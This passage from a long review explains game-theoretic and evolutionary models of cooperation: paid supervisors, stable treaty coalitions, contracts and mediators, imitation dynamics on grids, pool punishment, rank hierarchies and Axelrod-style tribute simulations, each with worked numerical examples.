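The tax removes second-order free-riding by making punishment a paid job. In a group of 100, turning one defector into a contributor brings an ordinary member 0.02 a round, less than the 0.05 it costs to monitor that person. A leader who takes a 3% tax collects about 0.06 from the same contribution, which is more than the monitoring cost. Hooper and colleagues note that the economists Alchian and Demsetz explained firms in a similar way in 1972. They argued that if workers won't monitor each other, they can appoint a specialist who keeps whatever the team earns after paying them.

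A single supervisor also avoids duplicated checks. Ten members who all watch each other make 90 checks a round, which reduces the group's total payoff by 4.5, while a leader makes ten, which reduces it by 0.5. Hooper and colleagues got similar results without this saving.

If cooperation is valuable and the group is small, members do better without a leader than paying a tax for one. They come to prefer a leader once the group is too large to sustain cooperation without one. When monitoring costs more, this happens at a smaller group size, because the extra cost quickly undermines mutual monitoring, whereas a leader can cover it from the tax. The model is evolutionary, so "prefer" means only that a willingness to join supervised groups spreads when the people who have it earn more.

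Whale hunting provides some support. According to Hooper and colleagues, the Inuit of northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales of around 10,000 kg in crews of seven to ten under a formal chief. Leadership was much weaker among the nearby Mackenzie Inuit, who drove 400 kg belugas into shallow water from one-man kayaks. But the Mackenzie hunters each kept whatever they harpooned, which removes much of the incentive to free-ride, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of group size or the difficulty of the task.

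### What restrains the supervisor

In the model, the main restraint is competition. The group picks whichever candidate asks for the lowest tax, and candidates undercut one another until leading pays no better than following. That happens when

t = (b − c + mn) / (b(n + 1))

With ten members, this is about 6.8%, and the leader and each member earn about 0.86 a round. With twenty, it is about 4.8%, because more members share the cost of the leader's pay.

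If only one person is willing to lead, the members' only protection is that they can disband, so they will accept any tax that leaves them even slightly better off than a group of defectors. With a tax just under 50%, ten members earn almost nothing and the leader earns almost 9.5 a round. The group's total is 9.5 under either tax, and every member cooperates, so only a measure of equality would show the difference.

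Even with rival candidates, a leader can take more from members if they would lose something by replacing the leader. Suppose a revolt would lose each of the ten members the equivalent of 0.1 a round. The leader can take almost 0.1 more from each of them, ending with about 1.86 while each member keeps 0.76. A leader who can monitor with fewer resources than any rival can also keep the difference, and members who have learned skills that are useful only under their current leader are easier to exploit.

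Hooper and colleagues expect voluntary leadership to explain only part of human hierarchy. Large settlements and uneven land, for example, can make people want a leader, but they also help powerful individuals dominate others. Even a despot has a reason to stop others from free-riding, because that leaves more to take.

Their model also leaves out some ways a leader could fail. Its leaders always monitor, and they punish only people who broke the rules, though a leader who taxed ten members without monitoring them would save 0.5 a round. The model has no shared stock, so it can't be used to predict whether a headman who polices a pasture would overgraze it.

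### Coalitions that hold together

The theory of stable coalitions began with the study of colluding sellers. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut output to raise the price. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had already observed that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

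A cartel may hold together anyway, because a member who leaves also lowers the price. D'Aspremont and colleagues defined two conditions:

- **Internal stability:** no member would earn more by leaving, given how the departure changes the price.
- **External stability:** no outsider would earn more by joining, given how the arrival changes the price.

They proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a cartel that meets both conditions, though it may be small. In their numerical example, the stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. If the firms are so small that one departure has no effect on the price, no cartel is stable.

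*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied this kind of analysis to environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little to improve on non-cooperation when many countries share the resource. In the version of the model that became standard, each country first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose what is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

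*Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) describes a simple linear case. Ten players each hold 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute. Each contribution gives every player 0.3, including the contributor. A player who contributes independently loses 0.7, so without a coalition nobody contributes and their payoffs total 10.

Members of a coalition count their gains together. In a coalition of three, one member's contribution brings the members a combined 0.9, which is less than the 1 unit contributed, so they all keep their units. In a coalition of four, it brings them 1.2, so all four contribute. Each member then earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, while each outsider gets the same 1.2 and keeps a unit, for 2.2. The ten agents earn 18 in total, compared with 30 if all contribute.

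| Members | Each member earns | A member who leaves earns | Total before anyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 30 |

The coalition of four holds because it would collapse if any member left. The remaining three would stop contributing, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1.2 to 1. If a fifth player joins and then leaves, the original four keep contributing. The fifth loses the 0.3 that their own contribution brought them but keeps the whole unit, for a net gain of 0.7. For the same reason, an outsider who earns 2.2 won't join for 1.5.

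The theory doesn't determine which four players will form the coalition. There are 210 possible coalitions of four, and every player would rather be an outsider. There may also be no coalition, because one country's decision to join makes no difference if everyone else stays out (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*).

Kolstad's general rule for the linear case is that the stable coalition size is 1 divided by the return each player gets from each contribution, rounded up. Here the return is 0.3, so the stable size is 4. A more valuable good therefore has a smaller stable coalition. If the return is 0.15, the stable coalition has seven members and secures 3.5 of a possible gain of 5. If the return is 0.6, it has two members and secures 10 of a possible 50. People may behave differently. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation,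 and Uncertainty* reports laboratory experiments in which coalitions grew when the good was worth more.

Coalitions can also be small when members choose how much to contribute. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) sets out a model in which each extra unit of pollution control costs a country more than the last. Suppose contributing x units costs x²/2 and gives every other country x. In a coalition of m countries, it is best for each to contribute m − 1, for a net gain of (m − 1)²/2 each. If one country leaves, the others cut their contributions to m − 2, and the leaver gains (m − 1)(m − 2) without contributing anything. A member of a coalition of four leaves because it gains 6 by leaving and only 4.5 by staying. In a coalition of three, a member gains 2 either way. No coalition larger than three is stable, and scaling the costs or benefits up or down doesn't change that.

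### Ways to enlarge the coalition

The most effective remedy is to deny outsiders the benefit. In *Coalition Structural Games and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Aşan and Sanver studied clubs that each produce a good for their own members only, and found that a single club containing everyone is the only stable arrangement. In the ten-player example, outsiders would earn 1 instead of 2.2, so they would all want to join. But exclusion is rarely practical on a commons.

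A penalty on outsiders has a similar effect. If it lowers their payoff by 0.8, a member who leaves the full coalition gets 2.9 instead of 3.7, so members stay and get 3.0. Harstad cites work by Barrett showing that such sanctions can support larger coalitions. Members still have to agree on who will bear the burden of imposing them, which is the second-order problem again.

Transfers help less when the players are all alike. To keep five members from leaving, a coalition would have to give each of them 2.2, or 11 in total, but the five earn only 7.5 together. The five outsiders could pay the fifth member to stay and still gain, since that member's contribution brings them 1.5 in total and the member needs only 0.7 to stay. But each outsider would rather let the other four outsiders pay.

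Transfers help coalitions more when members differ. Finus compared treaty rules in a climate model with twelve world regions. With open membership and no transfers, no coalition was stable, partly because countries such as China would have made most of the cuts and received little of the benefit. When members shared their joint gain in proportion to current emissions, a coalition of the United States, China, Central and Eastern Europe, and the energy exporters was stable. It achieved about 36% of the gain available from full cooperation. Equal shares led to a smaller coalition that achieved about 13%. No transfer scheme stabilized a coalition of all twelve regions. Finus warns that only the qualitative conclusions of such models deserve trust.

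A treaty could also be written to take effect only if everyone signs. Each of the ten players would then earn 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, so all would sign. But if one refused, the other nine would earn more by going ahead without that player (2.7 each) than by abandoning the treaty (1 each), and the rule works only if players believe the treaty would be abandoned. Finus makes a similar criticism of the core, a rival stability concept that usually favours full cooperation because it assumes that the rest of the coalition breaks up when a member leaves.

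Harstad describes models in which members expect one departure to cause others and cannot return once they leave. In the ten-player example, coalitions of four and eight would then both be stable. If one of the eight left, the remaining seven would not form a stable coalition, and members would keep leaving until four remained. The first to leave would end up with 2.2, less than the 2.4 they earned as one of eight. Full cooperation would still fail, because the coalition would shrink only to eight members, and the first to leave would earn 3.4 instead of 3.

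Less ambitious treaties can attract more members, which may partly explain why nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement while only 37 committed to cuts under the Kyoto Protocol. In Harstad's model, a coalition can sustain up to 1 + 2/w members, where w is the weight members give each other's interests and 1 is full weight. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.5 raises the maximum from three countries to five. Each member still contributes 2 units, so the total rises from 6 to 10.

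All these results concern the decision to join a treaty. As Finus points out, membership models assume that countries comply once they have signed.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract can give players a reason to keep their promises. Tewolde and colleagues define it as an agreement to make payments between players that depend on their actions and sum to zero. Suppose two players in the standard prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy, and neither player pays anything when both cooperate.

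A mediator is a third party to whom players can delegate their moves, as drivers do when they let a navigation service choose their route. Its choices depend on who has delegated, and everyone knows its plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate earn 3 each. If one defects instead, the mediator defects for the other, and both earn 1. Delegating never earns less than defecting, because the mediator cooperates only when both players have delegated.

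In Theorem 1 of *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some combination of moves would pay every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the game does, then with contracts or a mediator there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players receive those higher payoffs. If another round is likely enough, the same holds for repeated play and for players who keep changing partners but can see everyone's full history.

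In the version they analyse, players propose contracts or mediators and vote on them. Each player then decides whether to accept the winning contract or, if a mediator wins, whether to delegate to it. The ten players could agree that everyone who contributes collects 0.1 from each of the other nine. Contributing costs a player 0.7 after the return on their own unit, but the other players pay them 0.9, so they gain by contributing whatever the others do. If all ten contribute, the payments cancel out and the total is 30.

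That is a much better outcome than the 18 from the stable coalition of four, mainly because the contract takes effect only if all ten players accept it. A player who refuses it therefore ends up with 1. If the other nine could then sign a similar contract among themselves, a player who refused would get 3.7, and the original free-rider problem would return. The proof for mediators also relies on unanimity, since the mediator plays the better moves only if everyone delegates.

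Full histories matter when players keep changing partners. A new partner who knows only that a player defected in the last round can't tell whether that player exploited a cooperator or punished a defector. If punishing ruins a player's own reputation, players may prefer not to punish, a problem called second-order free-riding. In the proof, a player loses a good reputation only by departing from the agreed move when all their partners are in good standing. With records that omit the partners' own histories, Tewolde and colleagues could prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists, in which the threats need not be credible.

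### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that players make the agreed payments and that the mediator keeps to its plan. Countries have no third party that can guarantee this. A group that appoints an enforcer has to restrain that enforcer, just as members have to restrain a leader.

How players make a contract also matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players who can promise payments only unilaterally will not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This is partly why later work often requires players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

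Players also need to find a good proposal, and they may disagree about which one is good. Under one possible contract, all ten players contribute and nine of them each pay the tenth 1. The nine then earn 2 each and the tenth earns 12. Everyone does better than the 1 they would get without cooperation, so players who care only about their own payoffs could accept this contract.

Above all, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach. Everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because if nine players are going to reject it, the tenth gains nothing by accepting. In theory, contracts, mediators, repetition and full histories can all support the same cooperative outcome, but when Tewolde and colleagues tested them on language models, the amount of cooperation differed widely.

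## Population models in which agents copy successful neighbours

Population models can show how players might reach one equilibrium instead of another. They start with a mix of strategies and track how it changes as players copy those who earn more. The players only need to see what others did and how much it earned them, so they don't estimate the value of each action as a Q-learner does.

### How copying spreads defection

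A round of a typical model has three steps. Everyone plays the game and earns a payoff. Each player then picks another player at random and compares earnings. If the other player earned more, the player may copy that strategy, and a bigger gap makes copying more likely. If player i earned πᵢ and player j earned more, πⱼ, the probability that i copies j is

(πⱼ − πᵢ) / Φ

where Φ is the largest gap the game allows, so that the probability never exceeds 1. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, call this the replicator rule, or proportional imitation.

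Suppose 90% of a population cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and the population is well-mixed, meaning that anyone can meet anyone. Cooperators earn 2.7 on average and defectors earn 4.6. A cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability equal to the gap in their earnings divided by the largest possible gap, which is 1.9/5, or 38%. One player in ten is a defector, so about 3.8% of cooperators switch in the first round, while no defectors switch to cooperating.

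As cooperators disappear, defectors have fewer players to exploit and their earnings fall towards 1. They still earn more than the remaining cooperators, so the copying continues. The population's average payoff drops from 2.89 to 1, even though every player who switched copied someone more successful.

In a large population, this process follows the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

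Here x is the share of cooperators, and f_C and f_D are the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. With the standard payoffs, f_C − f_D is −(1 + x), which is negative for every x, so a single defector in a large population is enough to start the decline in cooperation.

Under another common formula, the Fermi rule, players sometimes copy a less successful neighbour by mistake. The probability that i copies j is 1/(1 + exp[−s(πⱼ − πᵢ)]), where πᵢ and πⱼ are their payoffs and s is the strength of imitation. If s is 0, the probability is always 1/2. If s is 1 and a defector earns 1.9 more than a cooperator, the cooperator copies the defector 87% of the time and the defector copies the cooperator 13% of the time. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of such models, the choice of rule generally doesn't change the outcome in a well-mixed population.

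The outcome depends on whom players compare themselves with, because the member of a group who contributes least always earns the most within that group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied payoff-based copying to language models. Copying favoured the lowest contributor in a single group of six, but favoured a model that contributed its fair share in larger populations facing moderate or high risk.

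### Clusters on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators can survive among copiers who have fixed neighbours. As May explains in *Necessity and Chance*, each square of their grid holds a player with no memory who always cooperates or always defects. In each round, players play their eight neighbours and also play once against themselves, which makes sense if each square stands for an organised group. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. All the squares then switch at the same time, each taking the strategy of the highest scorer among its occupant and the eight neighbours.

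On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator plays six of its nine games against cooperators, including itself, and scores 6. A defector on the other side has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3b. Cooperators therefore advance across such a border if b is below 2.

In a block of defectors, those at the corners do best, because each has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b. The cooperators next to a corner defector can also see cooperators further out who have no defecting neighbours and score 9. They copy the defector only if 5b is more than 9, that is, if b is above 1.8.

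Large blocks of defectors shrink if b is below 1.8, and clusters of cooperators stop growing if b is above 2. Between these values both kinds of cluster can grow, and they keep colliding and breaking up. Nowak and May found that the share of cooperators in this range fluctuated around 31.8% from almost any starting arrangement. In a well-mixed population playing the same game, it would fall to zero.

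Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that players in real societies don't all act at once. They repeated the simulation on a 99 × 99 grid with one defector in the middle, but updated one player at a time. Within about a hundred generations everyone was defecting. The same thing happened from any starting arrangement that included at least one defector, although cooperation recovered somewhat if players acted on out-of-date scores.

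May replied that simultaneous updating is realistic in some biological settings, and that he and Nowak had since tried one-at-a-time updating, irregular grids and randomness in who wins a square. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted for a broad range of b. Roca and colleagues later ran a wide range of games with both kinds of timing. Their results mostly support May, since timing usually made little difference, but it did matter in games like the one Huberman and Glance had chosen.

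How much a grid helps cooperation depends heavily on the copying rule. Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on several kinds of network. When players copied the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, as in Nowak and May's model, the grid greatly helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the other rules, including proportional imitation, the benefit almost disappeared. An earlier study had concluded that the rule hardly mattered, but according to Roca and colleagues, its simulations needed to run more than ten times longer to settle.

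An example suggests why. When b is 1.5, a cooperator beside the corner of a block of nine defectors touches two of them and scores 7, while the defector at the corner scores 7.5. If the cooperator copies the best scorer among its neighbours, it keeps cooperating, because a cooperator further out has 9 points. If it compares itself with one random neighbour, it may pick the corner defector and copy it. Such switches also make the border ragged. *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes*, EvoLudo's online simulation of the game, notes that clusters of cooperators are vulnerable along ragged borders.

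The 2009 review puts numbers on the difference. On a grid with eight neighbours, the benefit to cooperation ended at a b of about 1.7 when players copied the best scorer, but at only about 1.15 with proportional imitation. (Players in this version don't play against themselves, so a cooperator on a straight border scores 5 instead of 6, and the limit of 2 drops to about 1.67.)

A grid also helps cooperation much only if some of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other. With four neighbours per player, none are, and Roca and colleagues found that the grid supported cooperation little better than a random network with the same number of links. With six or eight, about 40% of pairs of a player's neighbours are linked, which helps clusters of cooperators hold together.

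Even when clusters form, they protect cooperators only because a defector harms nobody beyond the adjacent squares. On Hardin's pasture, an extra animal harms all ten herders equally, wherever they stand. The grid is a better model of many small pastures, each used by a few families who can see how their neighbours are doing.

### Opting out and paying for punishment

In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) asked whether copying could establish punishment in a well-mixed population. Their model draws random groups of five from a population of, for example, 100. Each contributor pays 1, which is tripled and split equally among the other participants. If all five contribute, each nets 2. Players get nothing back from their own contributions, so a self-interested player contributes nothing, and a group of defectors earns 0.

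Players can also stay out and earn 1 on their own, whatever the others do. This gives three basic strategies: contributing, defecting and not participating. The model then adds two kinds of punisher, both of whom also contribute:

- **Peer punishers** wait until after the game, then pay 0.7 for each defector in their group to fine that defector 0.7.
- **Pool punishers** pay 0.7 into a fund before the game. Each defector then pays a fine of 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group.

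Pool punishers contribute to the punishment pool even when there is nobody to punish. In a group of five pool punishers, each member therefore nets 1.3, compared with 2 in a group of peer punishers.

Players copy one another by the Fermi rule and occasionally try a strategy at random. Without punishers, the population cycles between contributing, defecting and staying out. When most players contribute, defectors earn more and take over. A population of defectors earns nothing, so players who stay out do better and spread. Once nearly everyone stays out, two contributors who meet net 2 each, compared with 1 for staying out, so contributing spreads again.

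This cycle gives punishers a chance to spread. In a group with four defectors, a lone peer punisher loses 1 on the contribution and 2.8 on punishment, while each defector still gains slightly, so nobody would copy the punisher. But when everyone else is staying out, two peer punishers who meet net 2 each, and two pool punishers net 1.3 each. Both amounts exceed the payoff of 1 for staying out, so either kind of punisher can spread before there are any defectors to punish. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, defectors took over.

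The fund's survival depends on whether pool punishers also fine people who contribute to the common good but not to the fund. Without that fine, a contributor among four pool punishers nets 2, while each of them nets 1.3. Others copy the contributor, the fund disappears and defectors return. With the fine, the contributor loses 2.8 and ends at −0.8, so the fund survives.

Peer punishment breaks down more slowly. When everyone contributes, peer punishers have no fines to impose and earn as much as ordinary contributors. Ordinary contributors can then replace them only by chance, and a single newcomer takes over a population of M with probability 1/M. If they replace the punishers, defectors return and the cycle starts again.

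Sigmund and colleagues worked out how much time the population spends dominated by each strategy. They assumed that players always copy someone who earns more and very rarely experiment. For a population of 100, their formulas give these percentages:

| Punishment available | Contributors | Defectors | Non-participants | Pool punishers | Peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | – | – |
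| Peer | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 94 |
| Pool, no fine for not paying in | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | – |
| Pool, with that fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Both, no fine for not paying in | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Both, with that fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Punishing contributors who fail to punish does not change the result under peer punishment. Peer punishers can recognise these second-order free-riders only when there is a defector they could have punished. If agents rarely experiment with new strategies, no defectors are present while punishers and ordinary contributors compete. Payments into a punishment fund are visible even when nobody defects, so pool punishers can act against second-order free-riding before it does any damage.

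When pool punishers fine everyone who doesn't pay in, including peer punishers, they take over the population, even though average earnings then settle at 1.3 instead of 2. Pool punishment is also more stable. If players experiment about 1% of the time, peer punishment collapses and most people stay out of the game, whereas pool punishment survives much higher rates of experimentation.

Placing the players on a grid changes one of these conclusions. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011), found that pool punishers could survive there without fining those who don't pay into the punishment pool. As in Nowak and May's game, local patterns protected a strategy that would die out in a well-mixed population.

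### Objections to the punishment model

Defectors and outsiders can use punishment too. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, as a way for punishers to protect themselves against competitors. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. They also cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

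The omission could matter a great deal, because the model's population can escape defection only by passing through a state in which agents stay out of the game. If two contributors met three non-participants in a group, and each non-participant fined each of them 0.7, the contributors would end with −0.1 each instead of 2. They could earn 1 by staying out, so nobody would copy them. The result therefore depends on non-participants not punishing others.

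Sigmund and colleagues point to experiments in which groups voted on whether to forbid punishing contributors, which they regard as a possible step towards a punishment fund. This is a reasonable reply for groups that can already hold a vote and enforce the result, but it doesn't explain how a population with no institutions would develop that ability.

Peer punishment also invites revenge. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) argues that this risk tempts people to leave punishment to others, which favours a fund over individual punishers. The model doesn't include the risk, so it may overstate how well peer punishment works.

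The result also requires that agents can opt out, which is a more serious limitation for a commons. A herder with another trade can give up grazing for a year, but a village with only one source of water cannot stop drawing from it. The payoff for opting out must also be higher than what a group of defectors earns and lower than what a group of punishers earns. In the example, this range is 0 to 1.3 for pool punishment and 0 to 2 for peer punishment. Sigmund and colleagues agree that this restricts where their result applies. They also leave open how people would set up the fund and "who guards the guardians", so the model can't show whether those who run the fund would keep the money for themselves.

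### Fights over rank

In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020) studied a hierarchy that emerges from fights between players. The players are divided into 500 groups, usually of eight, and all start with the same rank. In each round they choose whether to put effort into a joint project, and the whole group shares the proceeds equally. They then fight in random pairs. The winner takes the loser's proceeds from that round and gains a point, while the loser drops a point. The player with the higher score wins 90% of the time, so early winners tend to keep winning.

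Each player usually picks the action it values more, assuming that the others repeat their last move. That value combines expected material payoff with the satisfaction of following a norm of contributing. The weight on the norm, η, runs from 0 to 1 and starts at no more than 0.05. Players inherit it with small random changes. Every 40 rounds a new generation replaces the old one, and players who accumulated more leave more offspring, as do groups that put in more effort. Players don't copy one another, but success spreads the norm in much the same way from one generation to the next.

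With no limit on scores, ranks soon became fixed. About half the players contributed, mostly those with low scores, while higher-ranked players contributed little and took the proceeds. Attachment to the norm stayed very low because the players who might have benefited from it rarely reproduced. Lozano and colleagues describe this as a few players exploiting the rest, although in groups of eight the split was closer to even.

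The paper attributes the low-ranked players' effort to material self-interest, because contributing is their only way of getting anything. The model's formula suggests another reason. It multiplies a player's expected material payoff by 1/(1 + exp(−0.5r)), where r is the player's score, because someone stronger may take the payoff. At a score of −10, this factor is less than 1%. A player who would lose 0.75 by contributing treats that as a loss of about 0.005, so a norm weight of 0.02 is enough to make the player contribute. Some of the low-ranked players' cooperation may therefore come from how the model represents having little to lose.

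When scores were limited to between 0 and 8, most players ended up near the top or the bottom. Many had the same score, so the results of fights between them were close to random and players moved up and down the ranking. Rank then had little effect on earnings. In later generations cooperation ranged between 70% and 90%, and the average weight on the norm rose to about 0.4. Lozano and colleagues think that time spent at the bottom favours the norm, and that mobility then lets players who hold it reproduce as often as anyone else.

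The effect weakened in groups of 24, where the range of scores was wider. Cooperation rose early in each generation and then fell back towards 50%, and high-ranked players again mostly didn't contribute.

In another version, scores faded over time instead of having fixed limits. In groups of eight, faster fading led to more cooperation, and almost everyone contributed once scores lost at least half their value each round. At that speed, most players had nearly equal scores, and each side had a nearly even chance of winning a fight.

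These results show that a hierarchy can coexist with cooperation, but not that it produces cooperation. In small groups with fading scores, players contributed most when rank mattered least. The model has no stock to deplete and no leader who monitors anyone. High rank only improves a player's chance of taking other people's proceeds, so the results don't apply to the paid supervisor in Hooper and colleagues' model. They do suggest that it matters whether people at the top can lose their position.

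### Would real learners take the same path?

Sigmund and colleagues describe their model as a "proof of principle". In a population that starts with only defectors, copying and occasional experiments can lead to a stable system of enforcement, without foresight, altruism or a ruler. This answers the claim that self-interested players could never establish one. It doesn't show that agents who learn in some other way would do so in the same way.

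Sigmund and colleagues' model assumes that players have reliable earnings to compare, because they play many games between updates. The 2009 review shows what can happen with fewer games, using a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0.01 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.25 and the defector 0.75. If only one pair plays between updates, defectors take over from almost any starting mix. This happens because the strategies compete only when a cooperator has just met a defector, and the defector always earns more in that meeting. With ten or more games between updates, cooperation wins as expected.

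The modeller also chooses how players learn. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who plays the best reply to its neighbours' current moves will defect on any network. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) notes that if players could also change their copying rule, and only rules that don't support cooperation survived, it would be hard to argue that networks promote cooperation.

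Mangold and colleagues tested Q-learners on a partly empty grid. Each agent learned when to copy its best-scoring neighbour and when to try moving to an empty square, rather than choosing directly between cooperation and defection. Defecting against a cooperator gave 1.4 times the payoff of mutual cooperation. Cooperation disappeared at almost all densities and speeds of movement, with an exception when roughly 59% of the squares were occupied and agents moved slowly. Cooperators who copied formed clusters, but mobile defectors invaded them.

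Besides using learning agents, the experiment differs from Nowak and May's in giving agents four neighbours and letting them move. Even so, giving learners the option to copy the best was not enough to save cooperation. When Mangold and colleagues added a third action, staying put and keeping the same strategy, cooperation survived in settings where it had died out. The agents that stayed put and those that copied the best supported each other.

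## Grid and network simulations of coalitions and hierarchy

When agents copy others and interact only with fixed neighbours, this arrangement protects cooperation under some copying rules but not others. A series of simulations beginning in the 1990s adds leaders, who gather their neighbours into coalitions and charge them for membership. In several of these simulations, nearly every agent ends up in a coalition. But the rules usually force members to cooperate with each other, so the agents choose only whether to belong.

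### "Pay or else"

In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, Axelrod (1995) simulated how independent states might combine into larger powers. He saw this as a major way to prevent the tragedy of the commons.

Ten actors stand in a ring, each with a starting wealth between 300 and 500. Every year the program picks three of them at random, and each may demand tribute from a weaker neighbour. The neighbour either fights or pays 250, or everything it has if that is less. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth. If an actor with 400 fights one with 300, the stronger loses 75 and the weaker loses 100, so the gap between them grows from 100 to 125. At the end of the year every actor gains 20.

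An actor fights if fighting costs it less than paying. An attacker with 400 can do only 100 of damage, so a neighbour that would have to pay 250 will fight. An attacker acting alone needs more than 1,000 to make paying the full tribute cheaper than fighting. But a fight can leave the loser so poor that it pays the next time. In one run, actor 4 fought when actor 5 demanded tribute in year 9, but paid the following year.

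Actors also build up commitments to each other, which rise by 10 percentage points when one pays the other tribute or when they fight on the same side, and fall by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides. When a war breaks out next to an actor, it joins the side it is more committed to and contributes a share of its wealth that matches its commitment. For example, after paying actor 5, actor 4 supported actor 5's demand on actor 3, who also paid. Actors 3 and 4 then helped actor 5 fight actor 2.

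Commitments typically grew until the ring had split into two clusters. In each cluster, the strongest member collected tribute from the others and protected them from outsiders, and the others never fought it.

Tribute only moves wealth between actors, so the population's total wealth falls only when actors fight. In one of the five runs, fighting stopped after year 200 and total wealth grew steadily. In another, weak allies drew the strongest actor into a war in year 911. The strongest actor had little commitment to these allies and contributed 10% of its forces. Fighting on the same side raised its commitment, so it contributed 20% to the next war, and more after that. The wars of this period destroyed over three-quarters of the population's wealth. Clusters can therefore keep peace among their members while making wars between clusters more destructive.

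The model has no shared resource, and its actors never choose between cooperating and defecting. Axelrod described it as based on extortion, unlike his earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma. He also warned that a power that can protect a resource may not do so. The Soviet Union, for example, could have limited pollution from its factories but chose to maximise production.

Axelrod presented the model as an "existence proof" that simple local rules can produce larger organisations, which is a modest claim. Five runs with the same settings produced five quite different histories. In an article on what simulations of the evolution of cooperation can prove, Eckhart Arnold contrasts models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, whose core mechanism researchers can trace in real cities.

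### Leaders on a grid

In 2009, Juan C. Burguillo-Rial combined Axelrod's tribute with the spatial prisoner's dilemma. The model places 1,600 agents on a 40 × 40 grid, where each plays everyone within a set radius. An agent is independent, a member of a coalition or the leader of one. Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Cooperation on Complex Networks*, summarise the rules, which amount to the following steps:

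1. Agents play their neighbours. Members of a coalition cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. Independent agents choose for themselves, for example by a random version of tit-for-tat that tends to copy what most neighbours did last time.
2. Members pay their leader a share of their payoffs. The leader sets this tax.
3. Independent agents compare payoffs with their neighbours. An agent with the worst payoff in its neighbourhood joins the coalition of the neighbour with the best, or asks to form one. An agent with an average payoff joins only if it is already committed to that neighbour.
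4. Members decide whether to stay. A member that is doing well becomes more committed to its leader. A member with the worst payoff nearby switches to the best neighbour's coalition. Other members may also switch if they are committed to that neighbour, or become independent if the neighbour is independent and their commitment to their own leader is low. A member with no links to the rest of its coalition leaves.
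5. With a small probability, chance intervenes. It can change an independent agent's move or a leader's tax, or make a member leave.

Large coalitions also do more damage. When an agent meets a defector, its payoff falls by the logarithm of the size of the defector's coalition. With the standard payoffs, an outsider that meets a defecting member of a coalition of 100 gets 1 − ln 100, or about −3.6, if it defects and about −4.6 if it cooperates.

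Total payoff fell while coalitions fought one another and rose once one of them dominated. Salazar and colleagues report that, given enough time, a single coalition took over the grid, and agents then earned about 99% of the maximum and paid less than 1% in tax.

The payoffs themselves can explain the fall and the recovery. Suppose square coalitions of equal size cover a large grid, each agent has eight neighbours, and members of different coalitions defect against each other:

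| Agents in each coalition | Games between fellow members | Average payoff per agent before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all independent, all defecting) | 0% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 38% | 7.1 |
| 9 | 56% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 86% | 16.3 |
| The whole grid | 100% | 24.0 |

Agents who choose their moves at random receive an average payoff of 18. A population that starts with random play therefore loses more than half its payoff if it forms coalitions of four, and recovers only if those coalitions merge into much larger ones.

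Burguillo-Rial also found that imitation was about three times as popular as solitary learning. Coalition members follow their leader's policy instead of imitating or learning alone, so this doesn't show that imitation produced the cooperation.

### What the agents decide

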